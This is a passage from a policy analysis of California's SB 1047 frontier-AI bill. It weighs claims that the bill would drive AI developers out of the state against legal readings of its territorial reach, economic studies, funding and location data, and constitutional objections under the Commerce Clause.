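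The firm's statistics cover the whole technology sector. California ranked ninth among the states by number of new technology businesses in 2023, and San Francisco and San Jose both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. Google, Meta and Salesforce made mass layoffs in those years after hiring heavily during the pandemic, so the job losses are weak evidence about regulation.

The figures for AI, which come from the bill's opponents, look very different. *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, an Encina Advisors study dated August 12, 2024, and published by the California Chamber of Commerce, lists 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies as Californian. The Bay Area received 52.6 percent of the money invested in AI start-ups worldwide in 2023. California had a reputation for heavy regulation while its AI industry grew to this size.

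Encina Advisors concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industries would close or move if the bill passed. It conceded that the loss was difficult to quantify and did not estimate how many companies would leave. It argued that the bill would make developers unsure of their liability and inferred, without further argument, that they would leave. Part of its evidence was a question from Andreessen Horowitz about whether salaries, data and earlier training runs counted toward the $100 million threshold. The enrolled text settles most of that question because it counts only the price of computing power.

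The study's tax figures are also hard to use. It estimated that one "AI-related" industry paid $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023, but that official category covers most research in engineering and the physical and life sciences, not just AI laboratories. CalChamber (2025) later warned in a heading of the devastation of the entire AI ecosystem, but put the state's risk at "tens of millions of dollars" in future tax revenue. If that meant $50 million a year, it would equal the income tax of about 3,000 of the 111,259 people in Encina's category. A loss of that size would matter to the state budget but would not be devastating.

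In a letter of August 21, two days after legislators had rewritten much of the bill, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Lofgren had written two weeks earlier that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. She cited Meta, which had just decided to withhold an advanced model from Europe.

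Other opponents argued, in the coalition letter that Geek News Central reproduced, that compliance costs could discourage new start-ups from forming. California relies heavily on taxing capital gains, so they said "even a marginal shift" of start-ups to other states could hurt its finances. This claim is much smaller than Encina's and more believable.

### What a company would gain by moving

Moving lets a company avoid a cost only if that cost depends on its location. Rent and state income tax depend on where a company's people and offices are, so moving to Texas can reduce them. California's emissions standards for cars apply to every new car a manufacturer sells in the state, whether it builds the car in Fremont or in Japan, so closing a Fremont factory would not make them easier to meet. The prediction that developers would leave California because of SB 1047 depends on the bill working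 more like rent than like the emissions standards.

OpenAI's version of the argument needs an extra step, because the bill placed its safety duties on companies, not on engineers, and protected engineers who reported safety concerns. An engineer would leave only if work in California became slower, duller or worse paid than work elsewhere, and that would happen only if developers elsewhere could avoid the rules. Founders would have had even less reason to leave at first, because hardly any would have trained a covered model, though they might have worried that California would regulate them later.

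### Whether the bill would have followed a company out of the state

Wiener (2024) replied to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on July 1 that the bill covered "any developer doing business in California, regardless of where they're located", and that it worked the same way as the state's data privacy laws. A laboratory could avoid it only by not doing business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy. Wiener (2024) repeated the point to Lofgren on August 11. When OpenAI raised the prospect of companies leaving, he called it a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024).

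Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill's text required no link to California. Courts presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders, so the firm concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving. The NVCA seems to have assumed the same when it wrote about risks from models developed "outside California's jurisdiction".

Andreessen Horowitz was right about the wording. SB 1047 defined a developer as a "person" that performs the initial training of a covered model, and a person as an individual, a company or any other nongovernmental organization. Neither definition mentions California. The state's 2018 privacy law, by contrast, applies to companies that do business "in the State of California". The condition Wiener described was not in his bill. Legislators amended the bill twice after the firm pointed this out, but did not add the condition.

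The enrolled text of SB 1047 did not require a developer to have any connection to California. Taken literally, it covered every developer in the world, including a Texas company that had never sold anything to a Californian. Y Combinator had claimed that developers outside the state would be free of the bill "as written", but the text meant the opposite. A developer that left California to avoid the bill would have had to persuade a court to read a territorial limit into it.

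A court probably would have found some limit on the bill's reach outside California. The firm cited a 1916 decision in which the Supreme Court of California refused to apply the state's workers' compensation law to an injury in Alaska, and a 2020 decision that the state's labor law did not cover a nonresident's work in other states. The presumption against applying state law outside California does not hold, however, if the legislature clearly intended otherwise or if that intention can reasonably be inferred from a law's wording, purpose or history.

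The evidence on whether the bill reached beyond California was mixed. The bill required courts to interpret it liberally. Its drafters defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would be debilitating "in the state", which suggests they would have written a territorial limit elsewhere if they had wanted one. In his letters, Wiener plainly favored a wide reach, though California courts give little weight to what one legislator says he meant. But Semafor's *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI* reported that in a February interview he described the bill as a case of California "protecting California residents", and a court could have taken that as a reason to require some connection with those residents.

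A court would most likely have treated some of the duties differently from others. A company that sells subscriptions to Californians is acting in California wherever its offices are, so the ban on risky releases and the duty to implement safeguards would almost certainly have applied to it. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. Andreessen Horowitz cited that decision for its language about the limits of state power but did not mention that California had won.

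The duties that began before training are harder to apply to companies outside California. If a company's researchers and computers were all in Texas, it would have written its safety protocol, secured the weights and prepared a way to shut the model down there. California could have argued that these steps were a condition of later selling the model in the state. The company could have answered that the bill imposed them before there was anything to sell or anyone knew where it would be sold.

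| What the company does | Would the enrolled bill still have applied? |
|---|---|
| Incorporates in another state | Yes |
| Moves its headquarters, leaves its researchers in California and keeps selling there | Yes |
| Moves its researchers too, but keeps selling in California | Yes for the release; doubtful for the duties before training |
| Stays in California but withholds a model from Californians | Yes, if it uses the model or offers it to anyone else |
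| Leaves and does no business in California | Literally yes, but a court would probably have refused |

On this reading, OpenAI's version has slightly more legal support than the headquarters version. A developer that moved its researchers might have escaped some of the duties that applied before training, and possibly the whistleblower rules, which resemble the labor laws in the firm's 2020 case. It would still have had to test the model and would still have been responsible for releasing it. Moving only its headquarters or its place of incorporation would have made no difference. Many Californian technology companies are already incorporated in Delaware. If a developer had split itself into several companies to escape liability, the bill directed courts to disregard the arrangement and hold all of them responsible.

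Withholding models from California would have helped a Californian developer even less. The release ban applied to making a model available for commercial or public use anywhere, so a San Francisco company that blocked users in Los Angeles and sold to users in New York would still have had to comply. An out-of-state developer might have persuaded a court that the bill did not apply to a model it kept out of California, but on Wiener's reading it would also have had to stop selling everything else there. If such a company sold $1 billion of AI services a year in the United States, a tenth of it in California, it would have given up $100 million a year in sales to avoid compliance costs that were probably a small fraction of that.

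The European examples are weak parallels. Meta could avoid the European rules for its new model by not offering it in Europe, and its difficulty there was mainly with privacy law, over its use of people's posts as training data. Apple, which Andreessen Horowitz also cited, was delaying features because of a European competition law. But the two cases show that large companies will withhold products from a rich market of about 450 million people, so Lofgren was right that the idea was "not entirely speculative".

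### Earlier warnings about California's laws

Wiener's second reply, written on July 1, was that some people insist companies will flee whenever California regulates anything, and that "it never works out that way". He mentioned the state's privacy and climate laws, and the commentators who had announced that Miami and Austin were replacing San Francisco as the center of technology. He wrote that "Miami and Austin are not a thing" and that San Francisco had "quickly" come "roaring back".

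It is too strong to say that companies never leave, since Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise did. San Francisco's recovery is also poor evidence about regulation, because the city owed much of it to the arrival of generative AI and to OpenAI and Anthropic already being there. It might have boomed more under lighter rules, but nobody can check. The privacy law is his best example because it applies based on where the customer lives, but it is a good guide to SB 1047 only if courts would have accepted his account of the bill's reach.

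His examples do support the claim that companies put up with a good deal to stay. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of regional economies, who said that Silicon Valley "isn't going away because of reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance". Her best-known work attributes much of the region's success in overtaking the technology companies around Boston to engineers who moved easily between firms and shared what they knew. A developer that left would lose access to those people, and would have to persuade its own staff to move while competitors nearby were hiring. California law has helped keep engineers mobile by refusing to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Employers elsewhere fight hard for such agreements, so a rule that companies dislike can still be good for the region.

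The same reasoning also gives opponents grounds for concern, because if engineers stay because other engineers are there, a few large departures could lead to others. In 2023 the Bay Area received 52.6 percent of AI start-up funding through only 16.6 percent of the deals, so the money was concentrated in a small number of very large companies, which were the most likely to train covered models.

### Many small costs and a reputation

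The argument is strongest when it presents SB 1047 as only one of several reasons for companies to leave California. Andreessen Horowitz came close to this when it wrote that California was "largely seen as a difficult regulatory environment" and that the bill threatened to be "another government decision" pushing companies out.

A founder might think that being in San Francisco is worth $3 million a year to her company because she can hire faster and meet investors more easily. If each new rule cost her $200,000 a year, she would stay through the first fifteen and leave after the sixteenth. Legislators who looked at each rule separately would find that its cost was too small to matter, and they would be right until the sixteenth. California's legislature, as Wiener had told Lofgren, weighs its bills one by one.

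California's reputation could make this worse. A founder who has heard that the state is hard on AI companies may start hers elsewhere, even if the bill would never have applied to her. She might also expect a legislature that had just imposed a duty of care on the largest developers to extend it. These losses are hard to see, because a company started in Austin never appears in a list of companies that left California. *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future* (Fan, 2026), a brief published by a Silicon Valley business group in January 2026, after the veto, still listed competition from other states and regulatory uncertainty among the risks to California's lead.

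But founders' beliefs about the bill came partly from its opponents. A founder who believed the warnings about jail, or about modifying someone else's model, had a reason to avoid California that was not in the bill's text. If reputation decides where founders go, the effect of those warnings matters as well as the effect of the bill.

This version of the argument also has little to do with the duty of care. It applies equally to the narrower AI bills that Newsom signed that September and to most of the rules on harmful uses that opponents said they preferred, which would have covered far more start-ups. It gives legislators a reason to track how much regulation they impose in total. To use it against SB 1047 in particular, an opponent would have to show that founders minded a duty on a handful of giant developers more than rules that applied to themselves.

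## Evidence on whether regulation moves AI companies

Testing whether a law drives companies away requires comparing two places, or two periods, that differ in that law and in little else. That comparison is impossible for SB 1047, which never took effect. Economists have made it for other laws and for taxes, but mostly with firms and people unlike frontier developers. There is a record of where frontier developers have gone since 2024, but it can't be compared with where they would have gone under the bill.

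Announcements are weak evidence that regulation moves companies, because a company that wants a rule changed gains by saying it may leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI Act, and two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. Actual moves are hard to interpret too. In July 2024 Elon Musk said he would move SpaceX's headquarters from California to Texas, and called a new California law on schools and gender identity the final straw. But Texas also has no personal income tax, and SpaceX already had a launch site there. Companies that stay seldom announce it, so a list of announced departures leaves out most of the companies that faced the same rules.

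### How far inventors move when taxes change

The most careful study of skilled people moving between American states concerns taxes. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) used the home addresses on American patents from 1977 to 2010 to track "star" scientists, defined as the top 5 percent by number of patents over the previous ten years. Using about 260,000 yearly observations, it tested for each pair of states whether more stars moved from one to the other after the tax gap between them changed. Looking at changes within each pair removed the effect of permanent differences, such as Silicon Valley being in California.

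Taxes did affect where star scientists moved. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1 percent relative to another, the flow of stars towards it eventually rose by about 1.8 percent. Since few people move in any year, the number of stars living in the state grew more slowly, by about 0.4 percent a year. When New York cut its top income tax rate from 7.5 to 6.85 percent in 2006, it gained an estimated three star scientists a year. The moves came after the tax changes, not before, which makes it less likely that something else caused both.

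The study's estimate can also be applied to a developer's compliance costs. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers paid $500,000 each, must spend $5 million a year to comply with a state law, and recovers the money by cutting pay by 1 percent. If researchers in other states kept their full pay, the estimate implies that the company would lose about four researchers a year. Those losses would add up over a decade but would still be a small share of the staff. Researchers in California already accept a much larger cost for living there. In 2010, a taxpayer at the 99th percentile of national income paid 8.1 percent of that income in state income tax in California, compared with none in Texas.

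The calculation assumes that a company could escape the cost by moving, which is not true of every state tax. States that tax a multistate company's profits use a formula to decide how much of the profit is theirs. Some count the company's payroll in the state, and others count only its sales there. Moretti and Wilson found that corporate taxes affected the migration of star scientists where payroll counted but had no effect where only sales did, since a company could not lower its tax in those states by employing fewer people. Similarly, moving out of California would not have freed a developer from SB 1047's release duties if it kept selling there.

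The study is a limited guide to AI. It covers patent-holders in every industry, a much larger and more ordinary group than the few thousand people who can train a frontier model, and a lawsuit after a disaster is a different sort of cost from a known tax rate. Academic scientists in the sample did not respond to personal taxes at all, perhaps because they cared more about colleagues and prestige, and some AI researchers probably resemble them.

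### Apps and investment after Europe's privacy law

Regulation could also stop people from starting companies or launching products. The best-studied case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018 and carries fines of up to 4 percent of a company's annual revenue. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the entry of new apps then fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the missing apps were not all worthless. In the paper's survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided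 not to launch a finished app.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, objected that the study had no comparison group, because the law applied wherever a developer was based, and that it had overlooked Google's removal of outdated apps from its store, which began in 2018. Apple's store, which had always removed such apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect. This is a serious objection to the figure for disappearing apps, but less so to the finding about new apps, because the number of new apps entering Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018, which Google's removals cannot explain. The privacy law is the most likely cause of the fall in new apps on both platforms, although the exact size of its effect is doubtful.

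The study assumes that a developer launches a product if its expected revenue exceeds its cost, which also applies to AI models. A new law raises the cost, so products that were only just worth launching are dropped. Most apps earn very little, so a few thousand euros of legal advice can be enough to prevent a launch. A $5 million compliance programme would have deterred a developer planning to spend $100 million on training only if it expected to earn between $100 million and $105 million. The privacy law also applied to hobbyists, whereas SB 1047 would have exempted nearly every start-up. Possible liability could have mattered far more than the cost of compliance, and the app data cannot measure its effect.

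Venture investment in Europe fell as well. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared deals in Europe with deals in the United States and elsewhere, before and after the law. According to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the data ran from January 2014 to April 2019. European ventures closed 26.1 percent fewer deals a month than they would have if they had kept pace with American ones. The gap was about 31 percent for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30.3 percent for those less than three years old. The gap was largest in the first six months.

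This study's design is better than the app study's because it uses America as a comparison, but it may still overstate the loss. If an investor put money into Boston that would otherwise have gone to Berlin, the American total rose as the European one fell, and the gap between them counts that money twice. Comparing Europe with the rest of the world gave similar results, which makes this less of a concern. The study also ends less than a year after the law took effect, when nobody yet knew how regulators would enforce it.

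That early uncertainty is most relevant to SB 1047 because developers would have spent up to two years under the bill without state guidance. Uncertain law seems to deter distant investors especially. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared data-heavy industries with others, in Europe and in the United States, before and after the European privacy law. In the exposed European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent relative to the rest. The risk is smaller for California because so many of its investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, are local and can more easily learn what a state law means. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) reported that the Bay Area had received half of all the money committed to American venture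 funds over the previous decade.

The European studies are the best empirical support for SB 1047's opponents because they show that a broad law with large fines and unclear terms can reduce the number of new companies and products. They are weak evidence about a narrow law that applies to a handful of very large firms. None of them found companies moving away, but moving would not have exempted companies from the privacy law.

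### Where the money for AI went after 2023

The Bay Area's share of new investment rose after SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024, when it should have fallen if fear of California's legislature had been driving AI founders elsewhere. In 2023 the region took about 41 percent of American venture funding of all kinds, according to Crunchbase's *SF Bay Area Share Of Startup Funding Hits A Multiyear High* (2023). The table shows three narrower measures. The figures for seed funding, the first outside money a new company raises, are Crunchbase data republished by CryptoRank. The 2025 AI figures come from The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025* (2026), which reported on a study by Crunchbase and the conference organiser HumanX. The 2023 AI figures are the ones Encina Advisors used in its warning about SB 1047, and Encina's source may have counted differently.

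| Bay Area's share of | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American seed funding | 28% | 33% | 45% |
| AI venture funding worldwide | 52.6% | no matching figure | 60% |
| AI deals worldwide | 16.6% | no matching figure | 22% |

HumanX's *AI Investment Doubles to $211B* (2026) reported that worldwide AI investment rose from $114 billion in 2024 to $211 billion in 2025, so the Bay Area's share grew while the total nearly doubled. NVCA (2026), the yearbook of the venture investors' association that had opposed SB 1047, reported that California companies received $191.2 billion in 2025, about 60 percent of all American venture capital. Texas companies received $12.8 billion and Florida companies $7.2 billion.

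Five companies (OpenAI, CoreWeave, xAI, Anthropic and Databricks) account for much of this funding, having raised nearly $60 billion in 2025. Excluding them from both the state and national totals still leaves California with about half. Large rounds also distort the seed figures, since 14 deals at seed stage or earlier exceeded $100 million. Activity looks less concentrated when measured by number of deals. The Bay Area had 22 percent of American deals in the first three quarters of 2025, the region's second-highest share in a decade according to PitchBook.

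There is some evidence that AI start-ups are becoming more dispersed. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) cited a review by the consulting firm BCG that found over 70 percent of North American AI venture money going to Bay Area companies, but added that the number of AI start-ups had become "more national". New companies in Ohio or Georgia would produce that result even if no Californian founder had left. Still, it means more founders find they can start elsewhere, which opponents would expect if California were slowly losing companies because of its reputation.

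Opponents can also point out that nearly all of the growth in 2025 came after the veto, so Newsom's decision may have made it possible. A simpler explanation that also fits the timing is that investors wanted stakes in the leading AI laboratories, which were already in San Francisco. The region's share had reached a multiyear high before the bill was introduced, and its share of seed funding rose in 2024, when the bill was before the legislature for more than half the year. The 2024 figures are only modest evidence that the bill did not frighten investors, however, because investors who expected it to fail would have behaved the same way.

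### Headquarters and engineers

Funding statistics record money at the location of a company's head office, wherever the company spends it. There is much less data on where employees work. *Silicon Valley VC Funding Dominance in 2024*, an unsigned All Global News article, attributed to the investment firm SignalFire an estimate that 49 percent of engineers at the largest technology companies and 27 percent of those at start-ups were in the Bay Area. A single year's estimate cannot show whether these shares were rising or falling.

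The two best-funded laboratories have not moved their head offices. PitchBook (2026), with data through June 2026, listed OpenAI and Anthropic as San Francisco companies that had raised $181.9 billion and $124.3 billion to date. xAI is a partial exception. Musk incorporated it in Nevada and put its main office in Palo Alto, and SpaceX, by then a Texas company, acquired it in February 2026. Its acquisition by a rocket company is little evidence of how AI safety law affects where companies locate. When xAI objected to California's disclosure rule on training data, it sued and did not cite the rule as a reason to move.

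OpenAI came closest to a threatened departure. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed leaving California over its plan to become a for-profit company with ordinary shares for investors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, foundations, nonprofits and labour unions wanted the state's Attorney General to ensure the plan obeyed charity law, and Delaware's authorities were reviewing it too. About $19 billion of investment depended on the outcome. Stocktwits' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Weighs California Exit Amid State’s Scrutiny Of For-Profit Plan* described leaving as a last-ditch option that the company's AI researchers made difficult. OpenAI denied that it planned to go. Bisnow's *Report Says OpenAI Could Leave California, But Company Denies It* noted that it had reportedly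 been looking for another 200,000 to 300,000 square feet of space that summer.

The dispute ended with a memorandum of October 27, 2025, in which the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the restructuring and OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both its nonprofit and its new company in California. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before moving either. The promise is subject to the directors' legal duties and covers only head offices, so OpenAI could keep it while hiring all its new researchers in other states. OpenAI signed the memorandum four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53.

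Under the same memorandum, a committee of the nonprofit keeps the power to halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and OpenAI must tell the Attorney General before making any material change to that power. So OpenAI accepted a form of state supervision over how it handles dangerous models, and stayed in California. The state had unusual leverage, because it oversees charitable assets held there even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere, and moving the head office would not by itself have ended that oversight. In the memorandum, much of OpenAI's growth is credited to California's "talent and ideas". A company would say this to a regulator whose consent it needed, but OpenAI's office search that summer is consistent with it.

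One company talked of leaving when its structure and $19 billion of its funding were seriously threatened, then promised to stay. Complying with SB 1047 would have cost much less. On this evidence, the prediction that headquarters would move looks weak, and the larger fear that whole teams of researchers would leave looks weaker. It is harder to rule out that a company would open its next laboratory elsewhere, because nobody publishes comparable figures on where each developer's researchers work.

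### Data centres

AI companies have chosen sites outside California for large data centres. In June 2024 xAI chose Memphis, Tennessee, for its first large training cluster. OpenAI's partners built the first site of its Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres, beginning in Texas and New York. Looking only at data centre locations could give the impression that the AI industry had left California.

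Electricity prices explain most of why AI developers build data centres outside California. A data centre that draws one gigawatt continuously uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds about $88 million to its annual bill. That is more than seventeen times the cost of a $5 million compliance programme, and industrial customers in California have lately paid roughly three times the Texas price. Land is also cheaper in Abilene, Texas, and a developer there can often get a grid connection or build its own power plant sooner. OpenAI's partners and xAI chose their sites while the legislature was still considering SB 1047, and developers kept building outside the state after the veto removed the threat of the bill.

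Most of a developer's duties under SB 1047 would not have depended on where its chips were. The bill also had rules for operators of computing clusters, such as a requirement to identify large customers. If a court had limited those rules to clusters in California, an operator might have preferred another state, but for a project of this size the rules would have mattered much less than the cost of electricity.

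Housing affects where AI researchers work, much as electricity affects where companies put their data centers. A researcher who leaves San Francisco for Austin may want a garden, lower taxes or a shorter commute, and so may the founder who hires her there. The engineers already in San Francisco, however, give companies a reason to stay. Any study of departures has to separate these influences from the effect of a safety law, and none of the location data for AI companies separates them.

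### Products withheld from Europe and from California

A company can refuse to sell in a regulated market without moving. The clearest cases are in Europe, and in most of them the company or the regulator cited the law involved.

| Product | What happened | Law at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked Italian users in March 2023 after an order from Italy's privacy regulator | GDPR | Returned after four weeks |
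| Google's Bard chatbot | Google postponed its European launch in June 2023 after the Irish regulator asked for more information | GDPR | Launched a month later |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused its launch in June 2024 after Irish objections to training on users' posts | GDPR | Launched in a limited form in March 2025 |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta withheld them from July 2024 and blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment | No single law named; its dispute concerned GDPR | Licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded developers based in the EU |
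| Apple Intelligence | Apple said in June 2024 that it would delay these AI features | Digital Markets Act, a competition law | Reached European iPhones in spring 2025 |

Apple's case comes closest to a controlled comparison. The Digital Markets Act's extra duties applied to the iPhone's operating system but not to the Mac's, and Apple offered the features to Europeans on Macs but not on iPhones. This supports Apple's claim that the law was the obstacle, though Apple was in a dispute with the European Commission at the time and had a reason to make the law look burdensome.

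Most of the delays ended within a year. They concerned personal data and access for competitors, and no company in the table blamed a duty to prevent catastrophes. The European Union has had such a duty since August 2, 2025, when the AI Act began to require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the severe risks those models pose. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe five days later. The Commission could not fine anyone under those rules for another year, so the release is weak evidence about how developers behave when fines are imminent.

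AI developers would have reasons to stay in California even though its population, about 39 million, is less than a tenth of the European Union's. The founders and engineers who build on new models are concentrated there, and so are many of the developers' own staff. Refusing to sell there would also not have freed a Californian developer such as Meta from SB 1047's release ban.

SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, took effect on January 1, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new frontier models in the nine months that followed, and no developer seems to have offered such a model in other states while refusing it to Californians. Lofgren's warning that companies might withhold models from the state has not come true under this law.

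SB 53 is only a partial test of whether SB 1047 would have driven developers out of California. If developers had left over a duty to publish documents, opponents could reasonably have said that a duty of care would drive out more. Since they stayed, we know only that a duty to publish documents does not drive them out. SB 53 imposes no general standard of care, so it does not expose developers to the risk that companies feared most in 2024, that a court would decide after a disaster that their tests had been inadequate. A company cannot learn how much that risk costs until someone sues, but its lawyers and insurers might react long before then.

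The period was also unusually favourable to California. Investors were offering the laboratories more money than ever, so a developer that spent months moving its researchers would have lost a lot through the delay. If the boom ended, the same law could have more influence on whether companies leave. Still, the record since January 2026 is evidence against the broader claim about reputation, that any law aimed at frontier developers would start an exodus, because SB 53 was such a law and no exodus began.

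## The objection to a patchwork of state laws

A company that stayed in California and kept selling its models nationwide could still object that SB 1047 would be the first of many such laws. If fifty states each wrote their own rules for frontier models, complying with all of them would cost more than following one national rule. Opponents usually added that weapons and national security belong to the federal government, which has the experts. Testing the objection about cost requires comparing the states' laws with each other, while the one about expertise depends on what the bill would have asked state officials to judge.

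No state had a law on frontier models in August 2024, so the patchwork was still a prediction.

### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's answer

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called for federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws" in the company's letter of August 21, 2024, but he gave no example of two state rules that would clash. He wrote much more about national security. He thought the White House, the Commerce Department and the defense and intelligence agencies could best manage the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms the bill dealt with. He argued that states competing with them for the few qualified people would weaken everyone's work. He added that decisions about open and closed models involve export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters.

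Kwon did see a role for the states. He suggested laws on deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help with building data centers and power plants.

Wiener replied the same day in a press release, preserved by Longterm Wiki, that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This was nearly right, because Kwon objected to the safety protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models only on the ground that a state would be in charge. He didn't claim that any of the duties would be impossible for OpenAI to carry out. But Wiener went too far when he took this as an admission that the duties were "reasonable and implementable", since a company that thinks the state shouldn't regulate at all has no need to argue about individual clauses.

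Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the problem, but doubted it would. California had passed its data privacy law without waiting for Congress, which it would never have done by OpenAI's reasoning. Lofgren had opened her letter by noting that her committee in Congress had jurisdiction over AI and had written the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. But that act organizes research and imposes no safety duties on developers.

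Wiener's doubt has held up so far. Kwon cited three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, and none became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. He also relied on President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked the same month. In November 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal framework, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

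SB 1047 would not have stopped Congress from acting later. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a California law gives way to any valid federal law that conflicts with or displaces it. Opponents could reasonably have worried, though, that members of Congress might not want to override a law their own state had passed.

### What a state official would have had to judge

Kwon had a good point about expertise. Much of the knowledge needed to turn a textbook account of a weapon into a working weapon is classified, so a lawyer in the California Attorney General's office could not know whether a model had supplied the missing step. If the state had tried to enforce the ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a judge would have had to decide how dangerous the model was, possibly without seeing the most relevant evidence.

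Enforcing most of the bill's duties required less secret knowledge. An official can check whether a developer wrote a safety plan, ran the tests it promised and reported a theft of its weights. The worry about scarce talent had also weakened by the time Kwon wrote, because legislators had just dropped the Frontier Model Division, the state office that would have needed the most specialists. Wiener added that compulsory testing could only help national security.

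States already regulate some hazards that could kill many people. The federal government sets minimum rules for chemical plants, and California runs its own stricter programme, which it tightened for refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's plant in Richmond. Congress gave the federal government sole authority over radiation safety at nuclear power plants, but it had not done the same for AI.

Kwon's comparison of AI to the telephone and the internet has the same problem. He wrote that the federal government is the main regulator of both and that AI should be treated the same way. But when Congress created a federal commission to regulate interstate calls in 1934, it left local telephone service largely to the states.

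### Laws that differ and laws that conflict

The cost of complying with fifty sets of state rules depends on whether a company can reuse its work. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year on testing and its safety plan. If every state requires a copy of the same plan, and each copy takes $50,000 of legal work, fifty states add $2.5 million. If every state requires its own auditor at $1 million, they add $50 million.

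When state laws differ only in how strict they are, a company can usually follow the strictest one everywhere. It has a much worse problem if obeying one state's law means breaking another's. In the 1950s Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards and Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck driving between them had to change its mudguards to stay legal. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule in 1959. The patchwork objection is strongest when it rests on a direct conflict like this one.

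### The constitutional version of the objection

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener on August 2, 2024, that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because it interfered with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Judges use it mainly against protectionism, such as a state tax that falls only on other states' milk. SB 1047 wasn't protectionist, since it treated developers in San Francisco and Seattle alike.

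The firm relied on a secondary rule, the *Pike* balancing test, for laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. Such a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. The test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that buyers would know where the fruit came from, which would have required the grower to build a packing plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

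*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the case about California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, made it harder to challenge state laws for burdening interstate commerce. The pork producers first argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states, but all nine justices refused to adopt that as a general rule. The producers also relied on the *Pike* test, under which a court strikes down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. They lost because only four justices found both that courts could weigh this law's burdens against its benefits and that the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden.

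| Justices | Could a court weigh this law's burdens against its benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right that a majority had kept the *Pike* test. But a challenger to SB 1047 would have needed Sotomayor or Kagan to find a substantial burden, and they had not found one in the pork case, where producers expected their costs to rise by 9.2 percent. If complying with SB 1047 cost $5 million a year, as supposed above, it would have added only 5 percent even to the cost of a $100 million training run.

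The challenger would also have had to show that the law's burden on interstate commerce outweighed its benefits to California. The firm called those benefits "essentially nil" because the worst harms are already crimes, but that argument does not account for careless developers. Judges would probably have given more weight to preventing mass deaths than to Arizona's interest in the reputation of its cantaloupes. The firm also weakened its case by arguing in the same letter that the bill would not reach developers outside California, since such a law would burden other states much less.

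A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the pork case is different. A farmer can build new pens for the pigs he sells to Californians, but a laboratory cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for California, so one state's preferences may decide what all Americans can have. The difference is real, but under SB 1047 a developer could have tested one model, added safeguards and sold it everywhere. The argument is stronger against the release ban, which could have kept a model off the market altogether.

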